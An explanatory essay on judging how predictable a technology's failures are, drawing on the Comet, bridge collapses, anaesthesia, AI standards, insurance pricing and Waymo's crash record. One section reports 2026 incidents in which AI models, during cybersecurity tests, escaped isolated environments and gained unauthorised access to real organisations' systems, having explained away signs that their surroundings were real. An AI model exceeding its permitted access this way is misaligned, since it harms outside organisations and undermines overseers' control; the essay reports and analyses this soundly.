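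Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out to reproduce the change in cabin pressure on each flight, while jacks bent the wings. As in the steamboat boiler tests, using water made a burst less violent. The aircraft had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. After about 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, the cabin split open from a fatigue crack that had started at the corner of an opening in its skin. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of damage.

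De Havilland had tested for fatigue too. A section of cabin had survived some 18,000 pressure cycles, far more than the 1,290 flights of the aircraft lost near Elba or the 900 of the one lost near Naples. But the company had already used that section for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure. The strength test had stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracks than the metal in an ordinary Comet.

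A count of earlier failures could not have exposed this danger, because cracks grow with each flight and the fleet was still young. The chance of failure was rising, but the 3/*n* rule assumes that it is constant. The tank test worked because it took a complete aircraft beyond the age of those that had crashed. The tested aircraft lasted more than three times as long as the one lost near Naples. Fatigue life varied so much that a single test could reveal the kind of failure but could not establish a safe number of flights.

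### Bridges beyond their record

A design with a good record can become unpredictable again when engineers extend it. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker reported that major bridge collapses had occurred about 30 years apart. Two collapses of steel box-girder bridges in 1970 fit that interval.

| Bridge | Year | Type | Effect that designers had underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with iron ties | Sideways twisting of the girders |
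| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Iron truss | Wind pressure |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Steel cantilever | Buckling under the bridge's own weight |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Wind-driven oscillation |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates during construction |

Sibly and Walker found a common pattern. The first bridges of each type were cautious designs, and their success encouraged engineers to build longer or lighter ones. An effect that had hardly mattered in the early bridges then determined whether the structure stood. Designers had not calculated this effect because they had never needed to.

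The Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows how hard it can be to tell when a design has gone beyond past experience. Its deck was light, shallow and only 39 feet wide, 1/72 of the main span, compared with about 1/33 for the George Washington Bridge and 1/47 for the Golden Gate Bridge, both already in use. An engineer who judged by length would still have called the design a safe repetition, because its 2,800-foot span was well short of their 3,500 and 4,200 feet. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted the deck until it broke.

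The 30-year interval is weak evidence, and less convincing than the mechanism that Sibly and Walker described. It comes from a handful of famous collapses that the researchers chose afterwards, and it leaves out others, such as the Second Narrows Bridge in Vancouver, which fell during construction in 1958. Some writers suggest that 30 years is about how long it takes engineers who remember a design's original limits to retire. In the 1990s Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about failure, extended the pattern and suggested that another major failure was due around 2000. London's Millennium footbridge closed in June 2000, two days after it opened, because walking crowds made it sway. It did not collapse, and the forecast was so loose that it is difficult to judge whether the closure counts.

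### Whether predictability requires knowing the cause

General anaesthesia suggests that people can know a technology's risks quite well without fully understanding how it works. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and researchers have identified many of the nerve-cell proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still have no complete theory of how the drugs remove consciousness. In a 2012 review for *The Lancet*, Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. They found that deaths due to the anaesthetic alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

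Anaesthesia is less of an exception than it looks, because anaesthetists understand most of its failures even though they do not fully understand how it works. They know that a blocked airway starves the brain of oxygen and that too large a dose lowers blood pressure, and they watch for both throughout an operation. Human bodies also change very little from decade to decade, so anaesthesia's past record remains relevant to new patients.

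Doctors missed one kind of anaesthetic failure for more than a century. In 1960 two doctors in Melbourne, Michael Denborough and Roger Lovell, reported on a young man with a broken leg who was afraid of anaesthetics because ten of his relatives had died after receiving them. He had an inherited condition, now called malignant hyperthermia, in which certain anaesthetics make the muscles overheat. Such deaths were too rare to stand out in the overall death rate, which also couldn't show which patients were in danger. Once doctors knew the cause, they could predict who was in danger by asking patients about their families and testing those at risk, and then choose different drugs.

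An engineer who builds another bridge just like the last 50, on similar ground and in similar weather, can rely on their record without a full theory, but one who makes the deck narrower needs to know whether width matters. Measurement alone can therefore be enough to predict behaviour in familiar conditions, but somebody also has to know enough about causes to say which conditions are familiar. The five-part claim has the same weakness, because its operating conditions can include only what its author thought to list.

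### Perrow and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always produce failures that nobody foresaw. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

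Perrow blamed accidents in such systems on their complexity and tight coupling. Complexity means that small faults can combine in ways designers did not consider, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding a safety device may not help, because it also adds parts that can interact. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he accepted that they might be rare.

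Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead at organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Staff there trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem could take charge, whatever their rank. The researchers concluded that people can catch many surprises before they become disasters.

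Critics replied that these organisations might have been lucky or might run simpler systems than Perrow had in mind. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also questioned whether Three Mile Island fitted it. This kind of failure had already been recorded once, in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

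The two views are compatible as claims about predictability. Perrow may be right that new kinds of failure never stop appearing, in which case the estimate for a complex system would level off above zero. The Berkeley researchers may also be right that a good organisation keeps most of these failures harmless. An operator who accepts both views should forecast that new kinds will appear and support any claim about their consequences with evidence that staff can detect and stop such failures.

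### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several AI developers and testers learned that models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the unauthorised access.

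The search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic kept full transcripts and had reason to look.

Delays like this make recent months look better than they were. An operator who counts new kinds of failure by the date of discovery would have seen none in the spring of 2026 and a cluster in the summer, although the first incident happened in January. It is better to count by the date of the failure and to treat the latest months as incomplete.

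The average rate would also have been falsely reassuring, because an average over many tests can hide a set of conditions in which the failure is common. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, where testers had deliberately switched on internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). The two figures cover different models, tasks and definitions, so the ratio between them means little.

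Whether the incidents were a new kind of failure depends on whether failures are classified by mechanism or by consequence. In September Anthropic described two problems behind the incidents. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before, so it called the incidents more severe but not a new kind of misalignment. But unauthorised entry into outsiders' systems was a consequence new to Anthropic's published record, and an organisation that had been broken into would reasonably care more about that than about the mechanism.

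Even if Anthropic is right that this kind of failure was already known, that did not make the failure predictable. Its tests before release had not revealed problems this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, but expects that other gaps remain. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more groups of unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. These had minimal effects outside the company, but they show that the list of unintended actions was still growing.

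### Looking for causes inside a model

By September, Anthropic had decided that its first explanation of the incidents relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In July it had thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated.

The company changed its mind partly because of experiments that did not require a complete theory of the model. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Experiments like these identify the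 conditions that drive a failure, much as the Comet test linked the cracks to repeated changes of pressure. They did not reveal where the behaviour came from, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause when it searched its training data.

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour by examining its internal calculations. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which has proved difficult (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors built on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The work has become more urgent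 because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most of the neurons, or small units of calculation, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He worked on an early image-recognition network whose last layer seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He offers his broader view as a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media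 Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

The two estimates are less contradictory than they sound, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them together produce a decision. Such knowledge is useful for judging predictability if it leads to correct forecasts, and researchers could test this before a new model's release. One team would examine the model's internal workings and list the kinds of failure it expects, while a second team makes a list from behaviour alone. If the first list covered more of the kinds that appeared in the following year, interpretability would have supplied evidence about causes that a failure record cannot. Developers especially need that evidence because, like the bridge builders, they keep extending their designs beyond what earlier versions could do.

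## What standards and insurance terms show

Most people who depend on a technology cannot study its failures themselves, but they can look at the standards it meets and the terms on which insurers will cover it. When engineers can predict how a product will behave, they can usually express that knowledge as numbers in a standard, and insurers can use it to set a price. The existence of a standard or policy is much weaker evidence of predictability, because many standards contain no numbers about the product and insurers sometimes cover risks they hardly understand.

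### Four kinds of standard

A simple test of a standard is whether it lets a buyer state a number about a compliant product that they could not state before.

| Kind of standard | Example | What a buyer can state about a compliant product |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A vocabulary that defines "failure" | Nothing new |
| Shared test method | The European laboratory test of a car's fuel consumption | Its fuel consumption in that test, once the maker publishes the result |
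| Performance standard | The US brake standard for cars | It can stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres in the test conditions |
| Process standard | ISO 9001, for quality management | Nothing about the product itself |

Shared terms are still useful, because engineers cannot combine failure counts until they agree on what a failure is. A shared test method produces comparable numbers, but these may differ from results in use. The European Commission found that new petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. A buyer who knows this can still expect a car that used five litres in the test to use about six on the road.

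Some standards set a numerical design rule instead of a required result. The US electrical code, for example, generally limits a household circuit with 14-gauge copper wire to 15 amps, and the ASME boiler code has similar rules. Such rules depend on knowing how a design relates to its failures, as engineers know how much a given current heats a copper wire. Nobody knows of such a relation for language models, so we can't tell from the number of parameters in a model how often it will pay the wrong customer.

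A process standard specifies how an organisation must work. Richard Buetow, a quality director at Motorola, remarked that a company could get an ISO 9000 certificate for making life jackets out of concrete, as long as it followed its documented procedures. A certificate can still help with prediction if somebody has compared the failure rates of certified and uncertified organisations. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, airlines that had passed its safety audit had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. Safer airlines may be more likely to seek the audit, which would matter to a regulator deciding whether to make the audit compulsory. A passenger could use the difference in accident rates to choose an airline either way.

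### Why standards tend to follow a settled design

William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied innovation in manufacturing, argued in 1978 that designs in a new industry usually compete until one becomes dominant, after which manufacturers change the product less and concentrate on making it more cheaply. Of the roughly 4,200 cars built in the United States in 1900, 40 per cent ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. A standard for petrol engines would have applied to fewer than a quarter of them. By the mid-1920s almost all new cars had petrol engines.

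Once a dominant design exists, engineers can combine failure records from different makers, because the machines share parts that break in the same ways. Makers also have less reason to object to a standard, since it no longer rules out a design that one of them depends on for its business.

A committee that fixes a design too early can keep out better ones. In 1940 the American car industry adopted a standard sealed headlamp, which improved on lamps whose reflectors tarnished. The rules that made it compulsory kept replaceable-bulb headlamps off new American cars until 1983, long after European drivers had brighter halogen versions. A numerical requirement can also go out of date as the technology grows. British rules from 1894 required 16 lifeboats on any passenger ship over 10,000 tons. In 1912 the *Titanic*, at 46,000 tons, carried 20, more than the rules required, but they had room for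 only about half the people on board.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that may become outdated in the same way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is easy to check, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Since legislators chose the threshold, developers have found ways to get much more ability from the same amount of training, partly by letting models reason for longer before they answer.

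AI has a dominant design in some parts of the system but not in others. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. But developers keep changing the later stages of training, the tools and the permissions, which largely determine what an agent does. A numerical design rule for agents would therefore be premature, even if the right number were known.

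Performance standards set a required result, so they depend less on a settled design. A limit on stopping distance applies to both petrol and electric cars, and a limit on wrongful refunds could apply to any agent. Such a standard still needs a settled use and a test in which agents behave as they do in real work.

### AI standards in December 2026

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as a certifiable management system that covers governance, risk assessment and continual improvement. Because it is a process standard, two airlines could both hold the certificate even if one airline's agent made one serious error per 100 refunds and the other's made one per million. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, a year before the first of the incidents in which its models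 entered outside computer systems, and the certificate gave outsiders no way to forecast those incidents.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the supporting standards by April 2025, but the work fell behind. The EU has since postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The first requested standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was a process standard for quality management. Others cover topics such as risk management, data quality and accuracy.

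The EU AI Act may do more for predictability than the quality-management standard. It requires makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric they used, though it generally lets them choose the level of accuracy. Buyers will therefore have an accuracy figure, but they can compare it with a competitor's only if both makers used the same test.

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and organises a company's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models, a step towards shared test methods.

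Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made voluntary commitments under a White House accord. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" normally means procedures inside a company, so these will probably be process standards. The standards would be more useful for prediction if they included a measurable limit, such as a maximum share of test runs in which an agent may exceed its permissions.

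| Document | Kind | Number a buyer could state |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process standard | None |
| European standard on quality management (draft of 2025) | Process standard | None |
| Accuracy declaration under the AI Act | Legal duty to report a result | The maker's own figure, from 2027 or 2028 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Shared terms and process | None |
| NIST's guidance on benchmark tests (draft of 2026) | Shared test method | A test score, if the developer publishes one |
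| Internal controls under the White House accord | Probably a process standard | None known yet |

AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a performance standard. Its top grade goes only to chatbots that give unacceptable replies to fewer than 0.1 per cent of a set of hazardous requests. A buyer can state that number, but it covers only single replies to MLCommons's requests, so it is little help in forecasting what an agent will do with a refund tool.

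### How insurers build a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average cost, or severity. It then adds its running costs, and a loading for uncertainty and profit:

$$\text{premium} = \text{frequency} \times \text{severity} + \text{costs} + \text{loading}$$

Suppose each of 1,000 homes has a 1 per cent chance a year of a fire that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per home a year. Adding $200 for costs and a loading of $300 gives a premium of $1,500.

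The loading protects the insurer against bad luck and against a wrong estimate. If the fires are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year and will usually have between four and 16. With 100,000 homes, luck would rarely shift the total by more than about 6 per cent. But if the true chance of a fire is 2 per cent, claims will be twice the forecast however many homes the insurer covers.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to set premiums, excluding running costs, for cover against fires, floods and hurricanes. When two advisers agreed that the chance of a loss was 1 per cent, the average premium was above the expected loss of $1,000. It was 25 per cent higher than that when both advisers gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, and 30 per cent higher when one said 0.5 per cent and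 the other said 2 per cent.

Part of this increase may reflect a higher expected loss rather than a charge for uncertainty. An insurer who gave 0.5 and 2 per cent equal weight would use 1.25 per cent, which raises the expected loss by 25 per cent. Median premiums rose by between 50 and 92.5 per cent, which suggests that many participants also charged extra for uncertainty. However, only 41 of the 80 charged more in both uncertain cases than when the advisers agreed on 1 per cent.

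### Signs that insurers can predict losses

A single premium does not show how much of it is loading. Other features of the market are more informative, though each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it suggests good forecasts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers quote similar prices for the same risk | They have reached similar estimates | They copied one another or bought the same model |
| Policies have few exclusions | Insurers are willing to bear most kinds of loss | A low limit on payouts makes exclusions less necessary |
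| Prices respond to measured features | Insurers know which features predict claims | Insurers give a discount for something that does not affect claims |
| Claims are close to the forecast year after year | The forecasts came true | A rare disaster has not happened yet |

Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data breaches, shows that the existence of a price does not by itself prove that losses are predictable. Some American insurers based the early cyber prices they filed with regulators partly on what competitors charged. Prices can still contain information when claims data are scarce. Woods, Moore and Simpson's *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* used premiums filed by 26 insurers to infer the losses they expected. But the result only summarises the insurers' forecasts, and later claims are needed to show whether those forecasts were right.

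According to the rating agency Fitch, claims and related legal costs on standalone cyber insurance policies rose to 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, had become much more common. An observer in 2019 might have taken five fairly calm years as evidence that insurers could predict cyber losses.

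### Cover and exclusions for AI

Insurers are moving in opposite directions on AI. Some have begun to exclude it from ordinary business policies. CSIS cites a report that by April 2026 US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, it might refuse to pay even if the AI had worked perfectly.

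An insurer may have approval for an exclusion without using it. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that RAND, a research organisation, found no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. RAND concluded that the largest group of insurers neither excludes AI nor explicitly covers it. Customers with such "silent" policies may learn only after a loss whether they are covered.

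A smaller group sells explicit AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million for losses from problems such as false or inaccurate output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold a performance guarantee called aiSure since 2018. The insurer agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse.

The Munich Re policy comes close to a five-part claim about predictability, because it has to specify a system, a use, a measure, a threshold and a period. Suppose a tool has a true error rate of 2 per cent and the insurer pays if the rate over a year exceeds 4 per cent. With 100 cases a year, the tool would exceed the threshold by chance in about one year in 20. With 10,000 cases, it would practically never do so, and the insurer would lose money only if the tool or its inputs changed. An insurer that sells this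 cover cheaply for a heavily used system therefore expects its behaviour to stay the same.

A count of exclusions can make AI risks look less insured than they are. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that lists 14 AI risks against eight ordinary types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But most risks naturally belong to one type of policy. Even if each of the 14 were covered by exactly one type, 98 combinations would still be excluded.

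In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53 per cent of the combinations were covered, 20 per cent were excluded and the rest were unclear. The covered share looks favourable mainly because the list includes 14 products that explicitly cover AI. Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions, including marketing, and warn that the actual contracts would probably show less cover. The percentages do not measure how much money insurers have put at risk.

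### What the loss records contain

To price an AI agent's errors, an insurer needs to know how often they happen per task and what they cost, but the available records provide neither. A RAND study published in September 2026 examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. It found that 599 of the incidents (84 per cent) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people, and that 150 of the lawsuits (60 per cent) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. According to Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, businesses that merely use AI barely appear in the data.

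Many of these cases have little to do with predictability. When a criminal uses a deepfake to trick an accountant, the AI has done what its user wanted. When authors sue over the use of their books in training, the question is whether the developer broke the law, and the model's later behaviour may be irrelevant.

The insurer Allianz similarly separates direct losses, where an AI system's own mistake or decision causes harm, from fraud that AI makes easier, lawsuits over how companies govern or describe their AI, and losses that grow because a business depends on AI. Direct losses are the most useful of these for judging how predictable a system is. But insurers often record them as cyber or product-liability claims, and most are not yet set up to track AI's role, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

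Mixing kinds of loss also makes severity look harder to predict than it may be. CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI confidently generating false content. That describes the chatbot's error, but the settlement concerned pirated books, and another listed loss, $25 million stolen from the engineering firm Arup, came from a deepfake fraud. An insurer would price these risks separately, and might find that the cost of chatbot errors varies much less.

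CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. The database would help insurers identify kinds of failure and estimate their cost, but they could not estimate how often failures happen unless companies also reported how much they use their AI systems. The managers of the aviation system warn that its voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

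### Why insurers may exclude a predictable risk

Insurance terms can make a technology seem more or less predictable than it is. Insurers often sell cover before they understand a risk well, and protect themselves with low limits and high prices. According to CSIS, the first cyber policies in the late 1990s offered narrow cover with very low limits. A $25 million limit on an AI policy therefore shows that the insurer can afford to misjudge the risk, but not necessarily that it is confident in its estimate.

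Conversely, an insurer may refuse a risk whose probability it knows exactly. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 because an AI model fails. The insurer's position depends on whether they fail separately or all at once:

| | Failures are independent | All 1,000 firms fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Claims in most years | $0.4 million to $1.6 million | None |
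| Claims in the worst year in 100 | About $1.8 million | $100 million |

Each firm's losses are equally frequent and severe in both columns, but an insurer that can comfortably cover the losses in the first column could be bankrupted by those in the second. This is a concern because many businesses rely on the same few AI models. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers. They regard exclusions in general as choices by particular insurers, since other insurers often cover the same risk.

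Private insurers also limited their cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and governments took on part of the risk. Correlation between losses was only part of the reason. Hogarth and Kunreuther, in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, attribute the arrangements for floods and nuclear accidents partly to uncertainty about the probabilities. The largest AI losses involve both correlation and uncertain probabilities. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, points out in *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* that a model on which many systems depend has not yet failed on a large scale, so nobody can observe how often this happens. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

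Insurers also exclude risks because they cannot predict how courts will rule. An insurer might know that an agent will give 100 customers wrong advice next year without knowing whether courts will hold the airline, the developer or nobody responsible. A single ruling could also make a common practice unlawful for thousands of companies at once, which RAND calls a "legal shock".

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated. They note that many existing policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and predict that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did, into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They may well be right about the market, but a large market can develop without insurers learning which customers are likely to have a loss. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz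 and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements remained shallow.

An insurer's decision to exclude a technology from cover is weak evidence that the technology is unpredictable, unless the insurer explains that it lacks data on the product's own failures. Cover is better evidence of predictability when the insurer bears a large share of the loss, bases the price on measured error rates and finds after several years that claims match its forecasts. Insurers of AI agents have no such record yet, but insurers of driverless cars can already compare claims per mile with those of human drivers.

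## Judging driverless cars

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes more about its failures than any other operator of AI systems on public roads. Other American operators report crashes to the regulator but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

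A testable claim about Waymo's cars could read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Waymo |
|---|---|
| System class | Waymo's cars in driverless operation, with all software versions counted together |
| Operating conditions | Ordinary streets, not freeways, in its service areas in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta |
| Behaviour | Crashes that injure or kill someone, whoever is at fault |
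| Accuracy | The number of crashes falls within the range implied by the record up to June 2026 |
| Period | July to December 2026 |

The claim is about whether the cars are predictable, not whether they are safer than human drivers, but human drivers are a useful benchmark for how low the rate should be.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

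A driverless fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that it was safer. The same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Large improvements are also easier to detect than small ones. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, 580 million miles of driving would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that it was safer. But Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying the public, so the conclusion about testing before release still holds.

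### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals account only for random variation.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
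|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo's ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Even if Waymo's true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. A forecast of injury crashes in a similar new city should therefore start from Waymo's own rate rather than a percentage of the local human rate.

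Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorts crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 groups and reports the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the record to June 2026, these collisions make up 8 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 39 per cent of those expected from human drivers. For rear-end collisions, the shares are 48 per cent and 17 per cent.

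### How the comparison can go wrong

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that police never hear about. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

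The roads may also differ. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Neither record includes much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set one off are also 82 per cent less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

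Waymo leaves crashes in which nothing touched its car out of its comparison with human drivers, because police data on human drivers also omit such crashes. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the comparison would not include the crash.

Waymo's own researchers produce the analysis, using crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

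The total also combines many software versions, so a good average could hide a recent deterioration. Earlier figures help to rule this out for serious injuries. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports a 92 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and by June 2026 the reduction was 95 per cent. Both percentages imply about three such crashes in total, so Waymo apparently had none in the 100 million miles it drove between the two counts. Human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's serious-crash rate for those miles alone is 0.03 per million, well below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has the police report, so the latest count could still rise.

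### Independent studies and insurance claims

The IIHS researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real road crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 64 of these while operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

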